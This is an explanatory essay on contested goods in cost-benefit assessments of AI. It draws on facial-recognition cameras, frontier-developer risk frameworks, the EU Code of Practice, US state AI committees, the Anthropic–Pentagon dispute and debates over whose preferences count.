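# Contested goods in cost-benefit assessments of advanced AI

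## What is a contested good, and what is a cost-benefit ledger?

Cost-benefit analysis is a family of techniques for judging a decision by weighing its advantages against its disadvantages in numbers. Analysts typically reduce a problem with many dimensions to one, as Hansson explains in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* (2010), and usually measure it in money. Governments have long used the method on roads and pollution rules, and people now apply it, formally or loosely, to AI. For example, a city might buy an AI system that identifies everyone in public by matching faces captured on camera against a database. Ana, a resident who waits for a bus late at night, would pay to have the system because it would make her feel safer. Ben waits at the same stop but would pay to be rid of it because he does not want anyone to know where he goes. They can agree about everything the system does and still disagree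 about whether it is a benefit.

Real cities are close to this. *A city's push for facial recognition on public buses ignites debate* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Kansas City, Missouri, plans to fit up to 30 buses with cameras that check riders' faces against a list of banned riders, missing persons and people on a police watch list. The state government declined to help pay because of the facial recognition, and the city went ahead with local and federal money. In northern England, Preston has turned on facial recognition in 130 street and building cameras and North Tyneside in 193, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026). Neither council consulted the public first.

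A cost-benefit ledger lists the benefits and costs that assessors count and the weight they give each. Adding these up gives a net verdict on whether the benefits exceed the costs. A contested good is an effect or use that some assessors count as a benefit and others count as a harm or refuse to count, because their values differ.

Cost-benefit analysis can handle Ana and Ben wanting different things. When some people like a new road and others hate the noise, the analyst records what the road is worth to each of them and adds up the values. It is harder to handle a disagreement between two assessors who both know all about Ana and Ben. One counts only Ana's gain and Ben's loss. The other thinks a city where nobody can walk unrecognised is worse, whatever its residents would pay, and so enters the identification itself as a harm.

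### Four sources of dispute

Some disputes about facial recognition are factual, such as whether it cuts crime and how often it picks out the wrong person. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*, a poll of 970 adults in England and Wales in February 2026, 17% did not believe that the technology would help to reduce crime. A good trial could show whether they are right. Railton observes in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* (1990) that analysts ask experts what a policy will probably do instead of averaging popular opinion, but let each person judge how much the result matters to him. If Ben objects only because he wrongly thinks the cameras never catch anyone, the analyst can correct the belief and then ask him again.

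Other disputes are about value. Ipsos also asked people whether they would give up privacy in public if it helped the police catch more criminals. 53% would and 24% would not. Both groups accepted the same premise, so a crime study would do little to settle their disagreement. A detail of the design can even change whether an entry is a benefit or a cost. In Robinson and Potoglou's *Security, at what cost?*, 2,058 British internet users chose in 2008 between hypothetical ways of applying for a passport. On average they would pay £7 to give a photograph and a fingerprint, but would need a £19 discount to give a photograph and DNA. People are similarly split over persuasion. Prince and Wallsten found in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms* that the average respondent in Argentina, Colombia and Mexico would pay a little to receive advertisements, which most people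 would expect to be a nuisance.

Some objections that sound like a clash of values are only partly that. In a survey of 3,920 people in England and Wales for the UK government's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 8% said that police should never scan crowds for suspects. When asked about particular offences, 54% of those objectors accepted it for murder, and only 30% rejected it for every offence. An assessor who splits "face scanning" into narrower entries may therefore find less disagreement, though some people will still object to every use and others will still disagree about offences such as burglary.

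Assessors can also disagree about standing, the status of a person, or of a kind of preference, whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose a company uses AI to write messages that talk residents into purchases they would not otherwise have wanted, and earns $1 million. An assessor who counts everybody's gains will enter that profit in the ledger as a benefit. Another will say that a gain from manipulating people is no more a benefit to society than a thief's haul. Even perfect accounts from the company would not settle their disagreement. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, complained that analysts gave too little attention to whose benefits they count, and named foreigners and criminals among the difficult cases. The cameras raise both problems. A pickpocket might pay a lot to keep them off the buses, and the company that would run them in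 Kansas City is based in Tennessee, so the city has to decide whether to count an outsider's profit. Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, sort these questions into where, who and what: which territory, which people in it, and which of their preferences count.

The last source of dispute is control, because people may support a use under one government and fear it under another. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told McMurray that a narrow watch list today would probably grow. The UK government survey is consistent with this worry. In it, 81% of those who trust the police completely support police facial recognition, against 30% of those who do not trust them at all. This isn't proof, since people who trust the police may simply like policing. A 2026 University of Reading survey more strongly suggests that many people support the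 use but doubt the police, as about 89% supported the technology for criminal investigations but only about 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly.

History may matter too. In 2013, Patil, Patruni and colleagues asked train and metro passengers across the European Union to choose between hypothetical journeys. Passengers preferred cameras that recognise faces to every other kind offered, and to no cameras, but disliked letting police abroad see the footage. Greek passengers were unusual in not wanting anyone to store the footage, which the researchers tentatively connect with the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974. They concede that the same explanation should apply to Germany and the formerly communist countries, where passengers showed no such aversion.

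Better data would settle only part of these disputes. Suppose a flawless study showed that the cameras prevent exactly 200 assaults a year and never misidentify anybody. Ben would still object to them, and similar data on the persuader would not settle whether his profit belongs in the ledger. In disputes about control, records of how police behave today help only as far as they help forecast who will control the system in ten years and what they will do with it. Even a perfect forecast would not make people agree on whether tracking protesters, for example, is abuse or a way of keeping order. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) likewise distinguishes the empirical question of what AI does from the normative question of which uses are beneficial, and adds that there may be no obvious way to decide between cultures that answer the normative question differently. This is a problem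 for cost-benefit analysis if, as Trumbull argues in *Who has standing in cost‐benefit analysis?* (1990), the method is useful only so far as people broadly accept its value assumptions.

### Contested goods and their neighbours

The idea of a contested good overlaps with two established ideas, dual-use technology and externalities. A dual-use technology has some uses that nearly everyone considers good and others that nearly everyone considers bad. The same biological model, for example, can help to design a vaccine or a pathogen. With a contested good, people disagree about whether the same use is good or bad. An externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. Street cameras have external effects too, since passers-by are not party to the contract and, as DCU's *Balancing privacy and trust* notes, cannot opt out. But everyone downwind dislikes smoke,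 and usually the only difficulty is that nobody has put a price on it, whereas people disagree about whether the cameras' effects are good or bad.

Merit goods are things, such as schooling, that a government thinks people should have more of than they would choose for themselves. The dispute over merit goods is about whether to overrule people's choices for their own benefit, but Ana and Ben's disagreement doesn't depend on that question. Their disagreement also differs from objections to markets that people find repugnant, such as the sale of kidneys, where most people admire the donor and object to the payment. Ben would object to the cameras just as much if somebody gave them to the city for free.

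### The arithmetic

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain or avoid an effect. Willingness to accept is the least they would take as compensation for bearing an effect or going without it. Suppose Ana would pay up to $60 a year for the cameras. Ben would pay up to $40 a year to keep them away, but would want at least $90 to put up with them. His two figures can differ because his income limits what he can pay but not what he can ask, and because people tend to put a higher price on a loss than on an equal gain.

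A policy passes the compensation test, or Kaldor-Hicks rule, if the winners could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, the cameras pass by $20 if Ben's loss is counted as $40 and fail by $30 if it is counted as $90. Taken literally, the test requires the $90 figure, because Ben would need that much to be no worse off. An analyst who uses $40 is treating anonymity as something Ben has to buy.

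The gap can be very large for privacy. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans and found that the median person would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but would demand $80 to give access to it, a ratio of 16. Studies of other goods often find a ratio of about 2. A gap this large could reverse a verdict. In the Ipsos poll, 54% said that face-scanning police vans on their high street would make them feel safer and 13% said less safe. Suppose 100 residents split in those proportions, and each of the 54 supporters would pay $5 a month for the vans, or $270 in total. If the 13 objectors count at $5 each, they lose $65 and the vans pass by $205. If they count at $80 each, they lose $1,040 and the vans fail by $770. These totals are only illustrative, because the dollar figures come from questions about personal data, not vans. But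 the verdict would reverse at a ratio far below 16, once each objector counts for a little over four times as much as each supporter.

Money also measures preferences unevenly, because richer people can offer more of it. In the model that Patil and colleagues fitted to their passengers' choices, a ticket surcharge deterred people from households on less than €500 a month more than twice as strongly as people from households on more than €5,000. An equally strong preference for a camera is therefore valued at more than twice as many euros when the passenger is from the richer group. Hansson notes that analysts can correct for income.

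Passing the test also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Railton gives the best case for tolerating this. If the gains and losses of many policies fell more or less at random, everyone could expect to gain overall. He doubts that they fall at random, and evidence on face recognition gives him some support. In the UK government survey, people from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would avoid an area under live scanning, and McMurray describes successful lawsuits in Detroit by people who said that faulty software had misidentified Black suspects. If the same people keep bearing the losses, they have little reason to expect a net gain over time.

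Every figure so far measures a change from a baseline, which is what would happen without the policy. When the Kansas City cameras were not in place for the 2026 World Cup, the transit authority planned for up to 40 extra officers at stops and transit centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cameras would prevent harm worth 100 and the officers harm worth 80. The cameras' benefit is 100 if the baseline is doing nothing, but 20 plus any savings on wages if the baseline is the extra officers. Whittington, commenting on draft guidance for regulatory analysts, stresses that analysts have to forecast the baseline and that there is often no uncontested answer.

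The baseline also determines who counts as the loser. If the cameras are already running, taking them down is the change, and Ana is the one who needs compensating. If she would want $130 a year to go without them and Ben would pay only $40 to have them removed, removal fails the test. Installation failed too, with Ben's loss at $90. The test therefore rejects the change whichever state the city starts from.

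Expected value accounts for uncertainty by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. This is a natural way to express a dispute about control. If the system is worth +50 under an accountable government and −200 under an abusive one, a 10% chance of abuse gives an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = +25. At 20% it is zero, and at 30% it is −25. Two assessors who agree on both values can therefore enter opposite signs in the ledger because one thinks abuse is more likely.

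A dispute over an entry's sign moves a total more than most disputes over its size. Suppose the rest of a ledger comes to +20, and assessors disagree about constant identification:

| Entry for identification | Total |
|---|---|
| +50 | +70 |
| +75 (half as large again) | +95 |
| 0 (left out) | +20 |
| −50 (opposite sign) | −30 |

Raising the original +50 entry by half moves the total by 25. Changing its sign moves the total by 100, twice the size of the entry and as much as tripling it would. Opponents rarely enter exactly −50, and someone who enters −10 moves the total by 60. Whether the net verdict flips depends on the rest of the ledger. If the other entries had summed to +500, the dispute over identification would have changed the size of the net benefit but not the verdict.

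### One system, or the whole future

The problem comes up in two settings. One is the assessment of a single system, such as the cameras on a particular set of buses. British officials call this kind of work appraisal, which the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* describes as assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options for achieving government objectives. The entries are fairly concrete, and a city that regrets its decision can usually take the cameras down.

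The other is the macrostrategic argument, which concerns how a technology changes humanity's long-run prospects. It often ends in a net-risk verdict, a conclusion about whether the technology raises or lowers total danger once the risks it reduces are subtracted. Here the contested entries are large, and they are hard to see because they fall under broad headings. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* lists early warning of epidemics and civil conflict among the benefits of AI, and governments' power to watch and control populations among the harms. Both could draw on much the same capacity to monitor people. The paper also describes the hope that AI might help people reason their way to better moral views, and the fear that it will make propaganda more effective. Two people can read the same forecasts and reach opposite conclusions about whether advanced AI makes humanity safer because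 one counts mass monitoring as protection and the other counts it as tyranny.

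## How do AI developers and governments treat disputed uses now?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, seldom weigh a model's overall benefits against its harms before releasing it. Instead, they choose a few kinds of catastrophe and test how much the model could help someone cause one. If the model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, they add safeguards. They also mention benefits, but usually not as part of the test.

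OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, applies its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to its own models. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger before it releases the model. At the "Critical" threshold, where a model could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified stronger safeguards.

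OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each release. It considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work and how much danger other companies' models already pose. OpenAI says the same biological skills that could cause harm are also a route to "discoveries and cures", but the group applies the same test however many diseases a model could cure. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may well consider potential cures, but they would be weighing them informally.

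This approach makes sense for harms like a terrorist's plague, which nobody counts as a benefit, because a company can guard against them without deciding whether Ana or Ben is right. It works less well for contested goods. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If AI-written persuasion left 200 million adults each worse off by $100 a year, the total loss in a cost-benefit ledger would be $20 billion a year, well below OpenAI's threshold. The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. If a model would bring benefits worth 500 and an expected catastrophic loss of 50, it would pass a simple cost-benefit test with a net benefit of 450, but a capability threshold could keep it off the market until better safeguards exist.

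### How much risk is acceptable?

Someone still has to decide where to set a threshold, and that means considering the benefits again. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave an early account of what this decision involves. Companies at the time did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The closest was Google's 2018 promise to take material risks "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", which the paper called a very vague threshold.

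They proposed that companies state the acceptable risk directly, for example as the number of percentage points a system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Setting that number requires value judgements about how much harm a given benefit is worth, how far the cost of safety measures excuses leaving a danger in place, and whether to err towards blocking safe systems or releasing dangerous ones.

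Regulators in other industries have set acceptable levels of risk in three ways. Some look at the risks people already take, such as driving. Most seem to copy another industry or country, and a few do cost-benefit analysis. Copying hasn't produced much agreement about large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

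Part of the disagreement is about whether one large accident is worse than many small ones that together kill the same number of people. Dutch rules for the nuclear industry allow an accident that kills 10 people a yearly probability of up to one in 100,000. If the rules were based only on expected deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people would be one in 10 million. The actual limit is one in a billion, which is 100 times stricter.

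The main example of cost-benefit analysis comes from shipping regulators, who used companies' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation delivers for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss much of what AI might give society, such as fundamental scientific advances. Revenue would also count too much when goods are contested, since it would include in full the disputed $1 million of the company that talks residents into purchases.

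Koessler and colleagues advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were so unreliable. They thought regulators, who have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, should ideally set the acceptable level of risk.

Two years later companies had not moved far in this direction. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds and that some of their frameworks make "limited reference" to costs and benefits. Meta's 2025 framework pairs risk assessments with benefit assessments. Anthropic weighed risks and benefits when it defined the deployment standards in its 2025 policy. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework includes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. These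 arguments are about danger, so benefits have no natural place in them.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that cost-benefit analysis is suitable, since uncertainty is high and many of the harms are hard to quantify. They prefer to build on ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product-safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The more general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so it covers opportunities as well. But capability thresholds also tend to miss harms that are hard to quantify. Ziosi and colleagues concede that thresholds are poorly suited to dangers that a model's test performance does not reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. For example, a test of how accurately a camera recognises faces cannot show whether someone has a right not to be recognised.

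Established risk management also has a principle for judging net risk, "globally at least equivalent", which lets an assessor accept a new risk if risk reductions elsewhere are at least as large. AI developers mostly judge each risk separately, and the review found that their rules for combining risks are often missing or implicit.

Developers also use different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. When the baseline is another model, the total risk can climb without any assessment showing it. For example, ten successive models that each add 2% to a risk leave it about 22% higher. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It would have to judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce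 the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

### Persuasion at OpenAI

OpenAI has changed its mind twice about where persuasion belongs. Persuasion was one of the dangers that it tracked in its first Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates to December 18, 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI took it out. Since then it has tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

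- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to undo it.

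OpenAI wrote that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It still prohibits using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also rules out manipulating political views.

Persuasion fits the criteria badly because propaganda was already cheap to produce in 2021, and opinions usually shift slowly and can shift back. Critics can reply that this is a fault in the criteria. Ziosi and colleagues list manipulation and the erosion of trust among the "diffuse societal harms" of frontier AI, and criteria focused on sudden disasters will tend to miss diffuse harm, however large. A manipulated election might also meet the last criterion, since countries seldom rerun a national vote.

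The change also affected when OpenAI has to act. If the company tracks a capability, it must test each frontier model for it before release, regardless of how anyone intends to use the model. A ban on manipulation applies to particular uses, so OpenAI has to decide which uses count as manipulation. Experiments on how strongly AI persuades people are not enough to settle that question.

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) brought persuasion back under another name in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. This risk covers the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election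 interference. The threshold for harm is lower than in the Preparedness Framework, as systemic risks include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The imagined $20 billion loss from persuasion would easily exceed $1 billion, though it would be hard to call it a single incident.

So far OpenAI has done little with the manipulation category. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks and describes three tiers of capability for each. For manipulation it gives no levels, calls the tier "exploratory" and says the work is at an early stage. It attributes this to the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk area, which is odd because the company had started tracking persuasion in 2023.

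OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. This argument is stronger than the one from nascency, because a test can show how far a message shifts opinion but not whether a health charity or a foreign intelligence service will send it. Whether a contested good counts as a benefit or a cost often depends on who uses it. However, monitoring detects an operation only after it has begun.

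Calling the category "harmful" manipulation makes it a cost by definition. Few people will defend harmful manipulation, so the dispute will be over which campaigns qualify.

OpenAI may revise its approach again. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold.

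### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer must set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after testing, abilities that tests miss, and safeguards that people get around. The developer can express its estimate of the risk in words such as "moderate", as a matrix of likelihood against impact, or as a range of probabilities multiplied by a range of damage in euros. It then explains in a report on the model why it is going ahead. If the risk remains unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

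None of the requirements they describe calls for an estimate of benefits. A company could argue in its report that a persuasive model does more good than harm, but the test is whether the risk is acceptable. Expressing manipulation in euros would also be awkward, because someone would first have to put a price on a vote that changed for bad reasons. Companies' practice lags behind the Code, since their frameworks often leave out the safety margin.

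### State committees on AI

Governments that hope to use AI themselves may have the opposite habit. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched all 50 US states for official committees on AI, found 31, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. For each of nine areas, such as health and public safety, they gave every report 0 for not mentioning benefits, 1 for mentioning them in passing and 2 for discussing them substantively. They scored risks the same way, so each area could total at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks.

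The committees discussed benefits in more depth than risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture. A gap this consistent across all the areas and states would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. This wasn't because the committees saw themselves as promoters of AI, since more of them gave responsible governance as a motive for their work (15) than economic growth (11).

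The method probably exaggerates the gap. Migineishvili and colleagues note that committees tended to describe risks such as bias and misinformation without tying them to an area, so a score by area would miss many of these passages. When the researchers instead counted any mention of a risk, 44% of the reports raised misinformation, close to the 46% of documents in a large academic collection on AI risks. Other risks were still missing, including AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which no committee discussed but which came up in 48% of the academic documents. Depth of discussion also doesn't show how much weight a committee would give an entry, since a report could spend ten pages on chatbots and one paragraph on a danger the committee considers decisive.

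The examples the researchers drew from the reports include some contested goods. Under government services, analysis of public sentiment appears as a benefit and covert surveillance as a risk. Software that reads residents' posts to learn what they think of the governor could count as either. Under public safety, detecting criminal activity is a benefit and handling sensitive data is a risk, though a system usually needs the data to detect the crime.

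### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US military disagreed about who may decide whether disputed uses are allowed. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, started using Claude for military work in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

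According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth had also ordered every federal agency to stop using the products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic,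 even business unrelated to the military.

Neither side's terms leave much room for weighing costs against benefits. Anthropic's two prohibitions work like rights constraints, since each rules out a kind of use regardless of what it might achieve. Under "any lawful use", whoever makes and interprets the law decides which uses are allowed. If the law permits a form of monitoring that many people would call mass surveillance, the phrase covers it.

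Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and found one of the designations unlawful in August, describing the record behind them as "slim". In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the decision, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges' interference in how the military obtains vital AI during a war. The judges were comparing the effects of a delay rather than deciding the case, but neither harm they weighed concerned the people whom the military might watch.

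On September 25 the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to the summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026), the opinion treated balancing the risks of new technology as part of the Secretary's responsibility. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

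The political case for the government is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may decline the Pentagon's business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war, not firms that seek a profit. There is also a practical argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work".

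Anthropic's legal case is about the penalty for refusing. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complains that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

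Thayer's argument gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy its AI from another supplier, but a weaker reason to label Claude's maker a security risk. That label can make the company lose other customers and may deter future suppliers from refusing any request. To justify the label, the government needs the practical argument that Claude might fail or that the company might interfere, and the two courts, applying different statutes, reached opposite results. Neither ruling settled whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons count as benefits of military AI.

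On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

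## Does everything that people would pay for count as a benefit?

The courts in the Anthropic case did not settle whether mass surveillance is a benefit. Welfare economists, who study how policies affect people's well-being, would start by asking everyone how much they would pay to have it or get rid of it. Suppose three people in a city would each pay $60 a year for surveillance cameras. Ana wants to feel safe at the bus stop. Carl dislikes a religious minority in his neighbourhood and wants its members watched. The mayor wants to know whom her rivals meet. An analyst has to decide whether to count the full $180 as a benefit, only Ana's $60, or something in between.

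Economists have proposed at least four rules for deciding what to count. The analyst could count everything that anyone would pay for. She could count moral concerns only if people are worse off when the city ignores them. She could count only what people want for themselves, or only effects that people's own choices ought to govern. Economists call it preference laundering when an analyst removes some preferences before adding up the rest. Carl's and the mayor's preferences are the obvious ones to remove, but some of the rules also remove the preferences of people who would pay to protect the minority.

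### The thief's gain

Economists often use the example of a thief to test their views about standing. Suppose he steals a bicycle that he would have paid $150 for and that its owner values at $100. If both have full standing, the theft brings a net benefit of $50.

Gary Becker, who pioneered the economics of crime in the 1960s, counted offenders' gains, and most economists in the field have followed him. Some add that leaving the gains out would change only the size of their results. That is plausible for burglary, where victims usually lose much more than burglars gain. The argument is weaker for contested goods, because the disputed gain may be the largest item in the assessment.

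Trumbull tries to resolve such cases using the value assumptions that cost-benefit analysis already makes. One of them, arguably, is that people pay for things with what they own. A thief wants the bicycle without paying for it, so the method's assumptions already favor the owner. But this argument doesn't help with the mayor, because if the council buys the cameras, she can watch her rivals without taking anybody's property.

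Zerbe (2023), in *A Foundation for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, relies on the law instead. He values the thief's gain at zero because theft is illegal, and he takes the law as evidence that people would pay more to prevent theft than to allow it. He makes an exception when the law itself is in question. If a government is considering decriminalising a drug, for example, the analyst has to count what its users would gain.

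Zerbe also uses the law to choose between willingness to pay and willingness to accept. If Ben has a legal right to go unrecognised, his loss is the $90 he would demand to give it up. If he has no such right, his loss is the $40 he would pay. Zerbe imagines a starker case in the Dominican Republic, where poor people's combined willingness to pay for basic services is less than the services cost. If the analyst decides that they have a right to adequate services, she should instead ask what they would accept to go without, which is a much larger figure.

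Whittington and MacRae also point out that standing takes different forms: people can take part in the decision, have an analyst count their preferences, have an analyst estimate their welfare if they cannot express preferences, or be represented by someone they did not choose. A resident might vote on the cameras, a tourist might only answer a survey, and a toddler would need someone else to judge what is good for her. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, also asks how far into the future to count, which matters for a camera network that may still be in use after the mayor leaves office.

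### Counting everything

The most inclusive rule treats moral sentiments like any other good. In *Should moral sentiments be incorporated into benefit-cost analysis?*, Zerbe (2004) calls his version Kaldor-Hicks-Moral and counts every value people are willing to pay for. He developed it partly in response to a dispute about discounting, which gives future gains and losses less weight than present ones. Critics think discounting wrongs future generations. Zerbe would keep the usual discount rate and add a separate entry for whatever people today would pay to avoid that wrong.

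The case for this rule is that it is consistent. If Ana would give up $60 for cleaner air and another $60 to live in a city that treats minorities fairly, she values both equally, and an analyst who counts only the first will misjudge what she wants. Zerbe also doesn't think analysts are qualified to pick out the good preferences. He calls it "hubris" for them to decide what is moral, and since people disagree about morality, he would also count sentiments that others find immoral.

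One objection is that enough people with bad preferences could justify almost anything. Zerbe imagines that Donald and his friends like to beat up Joe. If Joe would demand $10,000 to accept this and each attacker would pay $100, the beating passes the cost-benefit test once there are 101 attackers. Zerbe replies that beatings are illegal, and that this shows the wider public's opposition would outweigh the attackers' enjoyment.

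This reply relies heavily on the law. Legislators count votes rather than dollars, and a small group that cares intensely can lose a vote even though it would pay more than the majority. The law may also permit what Carl wants. A city might lawfully put extra cameras on the streets around a place of worship, and then his $60 counts. When the city is deciding whether to allow a new kind of monitoring, its legality is in question, so even the mayor regains standing under Zerbe's exception. New technology will often raise cases like this.

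Zerbe can answer that people who hate discrimination count too and may well outbid Carl. But then the minority is safe only as long as its supporters are rich or numerous enough. Counting Carl's dislike also weakens the argument, which Zerbe accepts, that gains and losses even out over many projects, because the same dislike would count each time.

### When a moral concern affects welfare

*Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Posner and Sunstein, 2017) gives a narrower reason for counting moral commitments. It compares two shoppers. Jane has a seafood intolerance and spends an extra $1,000 a year at specialty stores, until a new law saves her that money by making supermarkets' suppliers label allergens. Sam can eat anything, but he cares deeply about dolphins and gives $1,000 a year to a charity that campaigns against the nets that kill them. When Congress sets standards for "dolphin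 safe" labels on tuna, it is less clear that Sam has gained anything.

Arguably, the law serves Sam's moral beliefs rather than his welfare. It also seems absurd to value dolphins by counting the people who care about them. If 1,000 people felt as Sam does, the dolphins would be worth $1 million, but they would be worth nothing if those people disappeared.

Posner and Sunstein agree that the moral importance of dolphins does not depend on Sam. But they treat his unhappiness at hearing about the wrong done to dolphins as a separate loss of welfare, like fear or disgust. They want cost-benefit analysis to count that loss, with willingness to pay as the best available measure. US regulators have reasoned in a similar way about prison rape and wheelchair access. Posner and Sunstein's approach leaves out anyone who would pay to protect dolphins on principle but would feel nothing if they died.

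The same reasoning applies to residents who would be upset to see a minority singled out. Unfortunately, it also applies to Carl, who is upset when nobody is watching that minority. Posner and Sunstein recognise the problem and list other preferences that people might pay to satisfy. Some people would pay to ban pornography, same-sex marriage, hate speech or contraceptives. Others would pay to reduce drinking, eliminate religious practices that offend them, close shops on Sundays, or control which bathrooms transgender people use.

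Posner and Sunstein limit the rule mainly on legal grounds. US agencies may not count a preference for racial segregation, because the Constitution forbids the government to act on it. Agencies may also ignore moral objections that conflict with statutes, such as a libertarian's distress at the minimum wage. Posner and Sunstein would also leave out people's feelings about regulation in general, because few people's happiness depends on how many rules the government issues.

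They allow that liberals may want to go further and ignore distress about other people's private lives. But they point out that if people suffer from knowing that two men have married, the marriage does affect others, unless one has already decided that such suffering doesn't matter. They would not count malicious preferences, such as what people would pay to see others in acute pain, but they leave open whether concern for welfare alone can justify the exclusion.

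Posner and Sunstein accept that US agencies should publish all costs and benefits, even ones that the law forbids them to act on. This principle is also in tension with the legal limit, because it might seem to require an entry for the segregationist's distress. They do not entirely rule out such entries, but say that in many cases working them out would be "both difficult and silly".

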